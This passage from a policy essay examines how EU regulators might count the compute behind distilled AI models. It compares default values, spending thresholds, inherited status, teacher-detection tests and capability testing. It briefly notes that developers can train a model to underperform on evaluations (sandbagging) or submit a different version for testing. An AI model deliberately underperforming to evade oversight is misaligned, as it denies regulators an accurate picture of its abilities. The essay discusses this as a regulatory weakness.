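Suppose a cooperative API customer used 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP of its own compute to train a student model. It bought 400 billion tokens in March and April and another 800 billion in May and June, all under the same product name. According to the provider's filing, the model behind that name had 300 billion active parameters until the end of April and 900 billion afterwards.

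| Period | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| March and April | 2 × 300 billion × 400 billion | 2.4 × 10^23 |
| May and June | 2 × 900 billion × 800 billion | 1.44 × 10^24 |
| Student's own compute | From the developer's records | 8.5 × 10^24 |
| **Total** | | **1.02 × 10^25** |

The student is just above the threshold. Without the dates, the regulator might have applied the smaller size to all the tokens and arrived at 9.2 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. The regulator would also get the teacher's training compute from the provider's filing. It would not count that figure under the present guidelines, but would have it if the rule changed.

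The regulator has to be careful that its reply doesn't reveal too much about the teacher's size. If it tells the developer that generation took 1.68 × 10^24 FLOP, the developer can divide by twice its token count and learn that the teacher averaged 700 billion active parameters. Even the answer "above the threshold" shows that the average was at least 625 billion. If a developer could keep asking about different token counts, it could halve the range of possible sizes each time. The regulator should therefore give only one yes-or-no answer for each student that a developer actually trains.

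The two weeks for notifying the Commission would have to start when the regulator replies, since the developer may not know before then whether its student model meets the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend a first notification when a developer commits its chips to a run, typically three to four weeks before training begins. The developer could file its token counts then and correct them if it buys more text later.

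### Hidden customers, abandoned datasets and foreign teachers

The divided duty works much less well if the student's developer hides its purchases, because nobody then names the teacher and the provider's filing goes unused. The provider may suspect a customer, as Anthropic did, but it can't prove from its logs what the customer did with the answers.

A regulator with a specific suspicion could still ask the provider for the suspected accounts' monthly token totals and the developer for its data-generation records for the same months. A developer that claims to have generated the text itself should be able to show which chips it used. Erben and colleagues also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, and the AI Act already applies the EU's whistleblower directive. An engineer who wrote the code that collected a competitor's answers would know far more than any audit of the dataset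 could reveal.

If an abandoned dataset is public, the present guidelines exempt its generation compute, so the regulator needs no figure. Under a rule without that exemption, the student's developer would name the dataset and count its tokens, and the regulator could often calculate the compute from there. The teacher of OpenThoughts3, for example, has open weights, so the regulator can do the calculation without the dataset team's help. However, it can't recover the figure for compute spent on rejected drafts unless the publisher recorded it. If the dataset names no teacher, the divided duty produces no figure, and the regulator has to use a default value.

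When the teacher model's provider is foreign, the Commission's ability to get information from it depends mainly on where the provider does business. A Chinese or American company that offers a closed model in the EU has duties there, and the Commission can ask it for information. If the company doesn't offer the model in the EU, the Commission has no obvious power over it, but can still require the student's developer to report the name, dates and tokens. To get information from the provider itself, the Commission would need help from the provider's home government, which may see the request as an attempt to learn about its leading companies.

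Open weights solve part of this problem, because the regulator can read the teacher model's size from its files, but not its training compute. Dividing the reporting duty therefore works best for foreign teacher models when the rule counts only generation compute.

### Objections

Providers will object that the size and training compute of their models are trade secrets. Providers of closed models offered in the EU already have to include much of this information in documentation that the AI Office can request, and the European Commission promises to keep confidential what it obtains through supervision. But a register of every leading model's size would be a more attractive target for spies and hackers than documents held by separate companies. Casper and colleagues list information security among the drawbacks of detailed accounting.

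The register could hold less precise figures. Suppose providers filed only a range for each model's active parameters, with the top twice the bottom, and the regulator used the geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two limits). The true generation compute could then be at most 41% above or 29% below the regulator's estimate. If that estimate is a fifth of the student's own compute, the estimated total would be off by at most about 7%, well within the 30% that the Commission accepts. A range would still be too vague for a student very close to the threshold, but the regulator could ask for the exact number in those few cases.

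A law could spare small developers by requiring reports only from developers whose own compute, plus an upper estimate of generation compute from their invoices, exceeds 5 × 10^24 FLOP. At the price of chip time assumed earlier, that much compute costs about $7 million, so very few volunteers would ever have to file. Publishers of free datasets could be exempt but encouraged to state the teacher's name and version, the dates, the number of tokens generated and the share they rejected. They know these facts while making the dataset, but often can't recover them a year later.

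A harder objection comes from developers that broke a provider's terms of service, because their reports could be used as evidence against them. Courts would have to decide whether a company could refuse to report on that ground, and the decision may depend on whether the company faces a contract claim or a prosecution. The scheme can at least avoid alerting the teacher's owner, because providers file figures for all their models in advance and the regulator never has to ask one about a particular customer's report. The law could also forbid the regulator from sharing reports with private companies.

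Confidentiality protects these developers less than it seems to, because the European Commission's template already requires many of them to publish the teacher's name. A developer that names the teacher in its confidential report but not in the public summary gives the regulator evidence of a second breach, so it may leave the name out of both. To get honest compute reports, lawmakers might have to let developers name their teachers only in the confidential report, but then the companies whose models they used would lose the information the summary was meant to give them.

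Customers may worry about surveillance if providers have to tell a regulator who buys their models' answers. The divided duty described here doesn't require a list of customers, since the student's developer reports its own purchases. A regulator worried about undisclosed student models might still want one. Erben and colleagues discuss "know your customer" rules for cloud companies, similar to the identity checks banks use against money laundering. The defunct 2023 US order included a version for foreign customers who trained highly capable models.

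Such a rule for API customers would need a high limit to spare ordinary businesses. A provider could report only customers who exceed 500 billion tokens in a year, which corresponds to 10^24 FLOP, or a tenth of the EU threshold, for a teacher with a trillion active parameters. But at 2,000 tokens per exchange, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would fall below that limit, at about 300 billion tokens. Anthropic also describes campaigns that used fraudulent accounts, and a limit low enough to catch such accounts would cover many companies that have never trained a model. It would be less intrusive to let the regulator request the token totals of named accounts, without the prompts or answers, when it has evidence against a particular developer.

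## Rules that work without the teacher's figures

If the regulator can't reach the teacher's provider, or nobody knows which model generated a dataset, the regulator can't complete the calculation in the previous section. It then has to use an official estimate, count money instead of FLOP, ask only whether the teacher was a large model, test the student, or regulate the company that made the student.

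The API customer from the previous section is a useful test case. It used 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP of its own compute to train its student, which learned from 1.2 trillion purchased tokens. The true total was 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU's threshold, but the customer couldn't have known that without the provider's figures.

### Default values

The EU has a similar problem with imported steel. Its carbon border adjustment mechanism makes importers pay for the emissions from making steel and certain other goods abroad. The importer doesn't run the factory, and its supplier may be unable or unwilling to disclose the factory's emissions.

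Under the EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM), an importer without the producer's emissions figures can use a default value. The law firm HSF Kramer's guide *Operationalisation and simplification of the EU CBAM* says an EU regulation sets a default for every product and exporting country. Each default is the country's average emission intensity plus a mark-up. If the EU has no reliable data for a country, it uses the average of the ten exporting countries with the highest emission intensities, according to the regulation's recitals, published on Europalov.

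The rules on CBAM default values have applied since 1 January 2026 (Finnish Customs, *Implementing Regulation on determining default values for the CBAM into force*, 2026). For goods such as steel, the mark-up on the default values is 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% in 2028 (Eurometal, *Draft CBAM default values act clarifies revision logic*). Except for electricity, importers may choose between the default and their supplier's actual emissions. The law firm O'Melveny says the rising mark-up should encourage importers to use actual data, which a third party has to verify.

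A regulator could do the same for teachers by publishing a number of FLOP per token for each class of model. The student's developer would multiply that number by the tokens the teacher read and wrote. The sizes in this example are invented:

| What the developer can show | Active parameters assumed | FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|
| An open-weight teacher | The true number | Twice the true number |
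| A provider's smaller closed model | 200 billion | 4 × 10^11 |
| A provider's largest closed model | 1 trillion | 2 × 10^12 |
| No name for the teacher | 2 trillion | 4 × 10^12 |

If the API customer used a provider's largest model, the default adds 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 1.09 × 10^25, which correctly puts the student above the threshold. But if all the text had come from the earlier version with 300 billion parameters, the true total would have been 9.2 × 10^24, and the default would have imposed duties on a student below the threshold. The developer could avoid this by getting the provider to confirm the smaller size to the regulator.

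For a dataset, the developer counts the tokens in the files. Suppose it buys 5 trillion tokens from a broker who doesn't name the teacher, and the teacher had 200 billion active parameters. The default for an unnamed teacher adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP, ten times the true amount, so the buyer has a strong reason to insist that the broker name the teacher. The regulator would also need a default for rejected drafts, such as assuming that one was rejected for each one kept. In a chain of teachers, the method counts only the compute the last teacher used for generation.

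The mark-up transfers less well than the other parts of the carbon rules. Suppose the regulator assumed an average of 500 billion parameters for the API customer's teacher. With a 10% mark-up, the student's total would be 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and with 30% it would be just over 10^25. A schedule like the levy's would therefore put identical students on different sides of the threshold in 2026 and 2028. Teachers also differ in size by a factor of 100 or more, so even 30% above the average would be far too low for the largest ones.

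The regulator can instead set the defaults near the top of each class. A default that is too high makes a steel importer pay more for every tonne, but it does no harm to a developer far below the threshold. If a developer used 3 × 10^24 FLOP of its own compute and bought 26 billion tokens, even the highest default in the table would add only 10^23 FLOP.

Copying the levy's free choice between actual and default figures is also risky, since importers will report actual emissions only when those are lower than the default. A developer that knows its teacher's size, because it owns or downloaded the teacher, shouldn't be allowed to use a lower default.

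High defaults also put less pressure to report on AI companies than on steelmakers. *EU Commission finalizes CBAM benchmarks, default values ahead of January 2026 launch* (Bolotova, 2025) quotes a buyer who said high defaults are "supposed to stimulate countries to report and verify actual emissions". A steelmaker that reports its emissions may win customers, but a model provider does not want to help a rival train a student on its answers. The pressure would work better on dataset brokers, who want to sell to developers.

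Someone also has to maintain the tables. The European Commission issued a correcting regulation for the carbon defaults in July, partly because values were missing for some ferroalloys from Zambia and Zimbabwe, according to Europalov. Models change faster than steelworks, so a table of model sizes would need updating more often.

### A lower threshold for students

Pistillo and Villalobos propose a default that doesn't require a token count. They suggest lowering the compute threshold tenfold for distilled models, because distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs by up to about ten times. The EU threshold would fall to 10^24 FLOP for these models.

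The API customer's student would be far above the lower threshold. So would a student that used the same amount of compute in its own training but learned from a public dataset or from the latest in a long chain of models, because the regulator only needs to know that there was a teacher.

The weak point of this rule is its factor of ten. Pistillo and Villalobos take it from cases that measure different things, including a student 7.5 times smaller than its teacher and a game-playing program that learned in 9.58 times fewer steps. In their graph of language models, the best students needed 60% less compute than models trained without a teacher, a factor of 2.5. On that evidence, the threshold should be 4 × 10^24. A single factor also applies equally to a developer that used a hundred answers and one that used a trillion tokens, so the rule still needs a minimum amount of teaching.

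### A spending threshold

Casper and colleagues want separate thresholds for money and compute, with either one enough to trigger the duties. They point out that human-written text is expensive but takes no computation, while model-written text is cheap but takes a lot. A developer facing only one threshold could change the mix to stay below it. Each measure also provides a check against error or fraud in the other.

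In California's vetoed SB 1047 and New York's original RAISE Act, a large model had to exceed both a compute threshold and a cost threshold, so the cost test reduced the number of models covered. In Casper and colleagues' version, the cost test increases that number.

To apply the rule, a developer adds up its invoices and the market price of any chip time on its own machines. Suppose the threshold is $14 million, roughly what 10^25 FLOP costs at the price assumed earlier. The API customer's own compute cost about $11.8 million. If it paid $10 per million tokens for the teacher's text, the text cost another $12 million, and the total is well over the threshold. If it paid $1 per million, the text cost $1.2 million, and the total is $13 million, just below the threshold.

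Purchased text therefore counts for more when measured in money than in FLOP. That may be useful, since some of the price helps pay for training the teacher. But a discount can also move a student below the threshold without changing the student, and two AI companies could agree to give each other free access to their models. To keep such deals from lowering the total, the regulator would have to value every purchase at list price.

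A rule that counts what a developer paid for the teacher's text misses public datasets, which are free. Private datasets can also be cheap, because a broker can sell the same files many times. Generating text with 2 × 10^24 FLOP costs about $2.8 million, but if 100 developers share that cost, each pays only $28,000 plus the broker's profit. When several models are trained in a chain, each on text from the one before, each developer counts only what it paid for its own teacher's text, so it doesn't need to know who taught that teacher.

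Erben and colleagues consider cost thresholds feasible but see little advantage in them, partly because the price of compute keeps falling. They estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million, half the figure used here, and that computation becomes about 1.35 times cheaper every year. At that rate, a fixed budget buys about 2.5 times as much compute after three years, so the regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover the same models.

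They also find it unclear whether salaries and failed experiments should count. Casper and colleagues partly answer this by excluding human labour, operations and hardware purchases from their definition of development. But their argument for a spending threshold relies on the high cost of human-written text, and it isn't clear whether wages for staff who write training examples would count.

Erben and colleagues think cost and compute thresholds measure the same operations, so they see little gain in replacing one with the other. That argument is good for a developer that trains on its own chips, but less convincing for an API customer, who has a bill but no FLOP figure for the teacher's work.

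### Inherited status

The regulator could also ignore the amount of computation and look at which model did the teaching. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that the same kind of duties should apply to a student as to a large model whenever its teacher was above the threshold, even if the student's own compute is tiny. Their proposal includes teachers that a company never released.

The regulator would publish a list of covered models, and each developer would check its teachers against it. The API customer would be covered if the competitor's model was on the list. A model trained on OpenThoughts3 probably wouldn't be covered, because its teacher, QwQ-32B, took only an estimated 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but a model trained on text from Llama 3.1 405B would be. In a chain of teachers and students, covered status would spread to nearly every model if it passed through every generation, but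 a small intermediate model could block it if it passed only once.

Such a law would also have to exempt students that had only trivial contact with a listed model, perhaps by covering only those that learned "substantially" from one. Defining "substantially" by the amount of text gives odd results. The table uses four students from earlier sections, regardless of their teachers' size, and assumes 18 to 20 trillion tokens of other training.

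| Student | Text from the teacher | Share of all the tokens the student trained on |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1,000 answers, up to 30 million tokens | 0.0002% |
| OpenThinkerAgent-32B | 100,000 traces, about 3.3 billion tokens | 0.02% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 12 billion tokens, read five times | 0.3% |
| NVIDIA's Nano 12B, text from Phi-4 only | 206 billion tokens | 1% |

A limit of 1% would catch only Phi-4's contribution to Nano 12B, which was mostly cleaning up web pages. It would miss OpenThinkerAgent-32B, whose average score nearly doubled after it trained on the teacher's traces. A limit low enough to include s1 would cover many small projects.

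Compute is no better as a measure. For ordinary fine-tuning, Pistillo and Villalobos would count the extra compute only if it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They chose this figure because 14.4% more compute improves a model's loss by 2%, which is enough to distinguish from chance. But training OpenThinker3-7B on its teacher's answers took only about 0.3% as much compute as its earlier training, well below that threshold.

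The law could instead use a rule based on how much the teacher improved the student. To find this out, the developer would have to train a second student without the teacher. Even then, the answer may depend on how the developer measures improvement, as it did in the OpenThoughts-Agent experiments.

A better rule would probably drop "substantially" and cover any deliberate training on a listed model's outputs, with an exemption for cheap projects. The exemption shouldn't depend on the student's own compute, because that includes the base model. For s1, the total was about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, almost all of it used by another company. New York's original clause had a more suitable limit, since it applied only if making the student cost more than $5 million in compute. The drawback of this exemption is that it would also cover a cheap but capable student.

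A rule that gives students their teacher's status will also cover weak students. Article 52(2) of the EU AI Act lets a provider argue that a model above the compute threshold poses no systemic risk. A similar provision could let the developer of a small student make that argument using the student's test results.

### Can a test identify the teacher?

Inherited status gives developers a reason to hide their teachers, so the regulator needs a way to detect them. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the most promising method so far. One co-author works at OpenAI, which has accused other companies of distilling its models.

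They collect answers from several possible teachers and measure how well the student predicts each one's text. Some text is easy for any model to predict, so they also measure an earlier version of the student and compare the two:

**Score = earlier version's loss − student's loss**

The most likely teacher is the candidate whose text gives the highest score, because the student has improved most at predicting it. The method picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students that the team had trained, and from ten candidates for all seven publicly released students tested. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. A positive result therefore shows that the student learned from a model, though possibly only a little.

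The results are much worse under conditions that resemble the API case. When the testers could see only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, not its reasoning, as with many closed models, the method never identified R1 as the teacher. Unusual instructions to the teacher also cut accuracy to 50%, though giving the candidates examples of the student's style raised it to 75%.

A regulator also has to decide whether there was an outside teacher at all, since the real one may not be among the candidates. When the team set the cut-off using other students of the same teachers, 83% of these decisions were correct. For teachers it hadn't used to set the cut-off, 61% were correct, compared with about 50% for guessing. With these teachers, the test also wrongly named another model as the teacher in 5 of the 19 cases where the team had removed the real one from the list.

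Rawat and colleagues tested students with a single teacher used in the last stage of training, so the method's accuracy on chains of teachers is unknown. As an exploratory case, they applied it to QwQ-32B and found signs that R1 was its teacher. If that is right, students trained on OpenThoughts3 also descend from R1, although the dataset's publisher had no need to mention R1.

Other methods don't solve these problems. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Taught You That?* that shared phrases are an unreliable sign of a teacher, while patterns of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech carry some information. They too assume a fixed list of candidates. The method in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) needs the student's weights but not the teacher's. However, the procedures they present are for models that classify or generate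 images.

These tests could help a regulator decide whom to investigate, especially if it can also ask for the provider's logs. They aren't reliable enough to justify imposing duties on a developer that denies having used a teacher.

### Testing the student

The European Commission can assess a model by its capabilities without establishing who taught it. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, using criteria in Annex XIII that include benchmark results and how widely people use the model.

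The procedure is the same whether the text came from an API, a public dataset or a chain of models. The Commission gets access to the finished student, runs a set of tests and compares the scores with those of leading models. The scores should reflect the text's effect on the student, even if a few thousand examples made a great difference or a trillion tokens made none.

Erben and colleagues list several ways benchmarks can mislead. Scores depend on how testers phrase the questions, and most tests cover only a narrow subject. A low score doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, because the tester may have failed to bring it out. A developer can also train its model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or submit a different version from the one it sells. Erben and colleagues recommend standard instructions and a varied set of tests combined into a single score.

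The comparison with the most advanced models creates another gap, because the standard rises as those models improve. A student that matches last year's leading model may fall below this year's standard, even if it can do something dangerous that the Commission worried about last year.

Testing every student model would be expensive, so the Commission needs a way to choose which ones to test. It could use Erben and colleagues' check for models that do unusually well for their declared compute. The Commission would plot scores against compute for models whose compute is known, fit a line, and look for students far above it.

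Suppose scores rise by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and models with honestly declared compute typically differ from the trend line by 5 points in either direction. If the API customer hides its purchases, its student will score 10 points above the line only if it performs like a model with about ten times its declared compute. Even then, if the differences follow a bell curve, about one honestly declared model in 44 would score at least that far above the line. A student that performed like a model with only 2.5 times its declared compute because of its teacher would score 4 points above the line and would not stand out.

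Specialised models would cause more false alarms. Erben and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% as much compute as its original training. The model would look suspicious on that test, although small models like it lack the broader reasoning ability of larger ones. Compute predicts average performance over many tasks better than performance on any one task, so the regulator should use a wide range of tests here too.

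The check will also become weaker as distillation spreads. If most of the models used to draw the line had strong teachers, the line already includes the teachers' contribution, and another student won't stand out. The regulator would need models it knows had no outside teacher, and fewer developers may be making those.

### Duties for the company

Epoch AI mentions regulating organisations instead of individual models as another way to avoid disputes over compute. Casper and colleagues also suggest that lawmakers could regulate developers or families of similar models. Neither sets out a detailed scheme, so the following is only an illustration.

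A law could cover any company that spends more than $140 million a year on computation for AI development, enough to buy about 10^26 FLOP at the price assumed earlier. The company would have to have a safety policy, report serious incidents, and test all its models above a certain level of ability. The regulator could check the spending against audited accounts and cloud contracts.

If a covered company distils a competitor's model, the student is covered too. So are students it trains on public datasets or at the end of a chain of distillations. The company gains nothing by hiding the teacher, because its duties would be the same without one. It also can't avoid those duties by making its models smaller, as long as it keeps spending.

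The obvious gap is that a small company can train a capable student. The API customer's project cost between $13 million and $24 million, so a company with no other projects that year would be far below the limit. Pistillo and Villalobos note that a team of six developed Orca, a student of GPT-4 and ChatGPT. The team worked at Microsoft, which such a law would surely cover, but six people at a start-up could do similar work without being covered.

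A large company might also set up a separate firm to train its student models. Casper and colleagues' broad definition of a developer would help prevent this, but an investment combined with cheap access to chips would be harder to classify.

The opposite fault is that a large company would have duties even if all its models were weak. Testing could limit those duties, since the company would have to do little for a model that performed poorly. The regulator would still know before training began who was building models, which it can't learn from capability tests alone.

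### How the rules compare

Erben and colleagues estimate that a full training run takes two to six months, and capability tests give a final result only after it ends. The other rules can apply earlier if the developer has already planned its budget and chosen its teachers. A developer that decides halfway through training to buy text would have to update its report.

| Rule | Data needed | Ease of gaming | Burden on small developers | Timing |
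|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default values | Token counts and the class of teacher | Moderate: a developer can hide purchases or claim a smaller teacher | Low if only developers near the threshold file | Before training, from planned purchases |
| Lower threshold for students | Own compute and whether there was a teacher | Easy if the developer can deny having one | Moderate: starts at about $1.4 million of compute | Before training |
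| Spending threshold | Invoices and market prices for chip time | Moderate: discounts, exchanges of access and free data | Low at a limit of several million dollars | Before training, from the budget |
| Inherited status | The teacher's name and a list of covered models | Easy with a hidden teacher or an intermediate model | High unless cheap projects are exempt | When the developer chooses its teacher |
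| Capability designation | Access to the finished student | Moderate: the model can underperform on purpose | Low if the regulator runs the tests | After training |
| Check for unusual performance | Declared compute and scores on many tests | Moderate: the same tricks work, and small gains go unnoticed | Low, apart from answering questions after a false alarm | After training |
| Duties for the company | Accounts and total spending on compute | Hard for a large company unless it can use a separate firm | None below the limit | Before any particular model exists |
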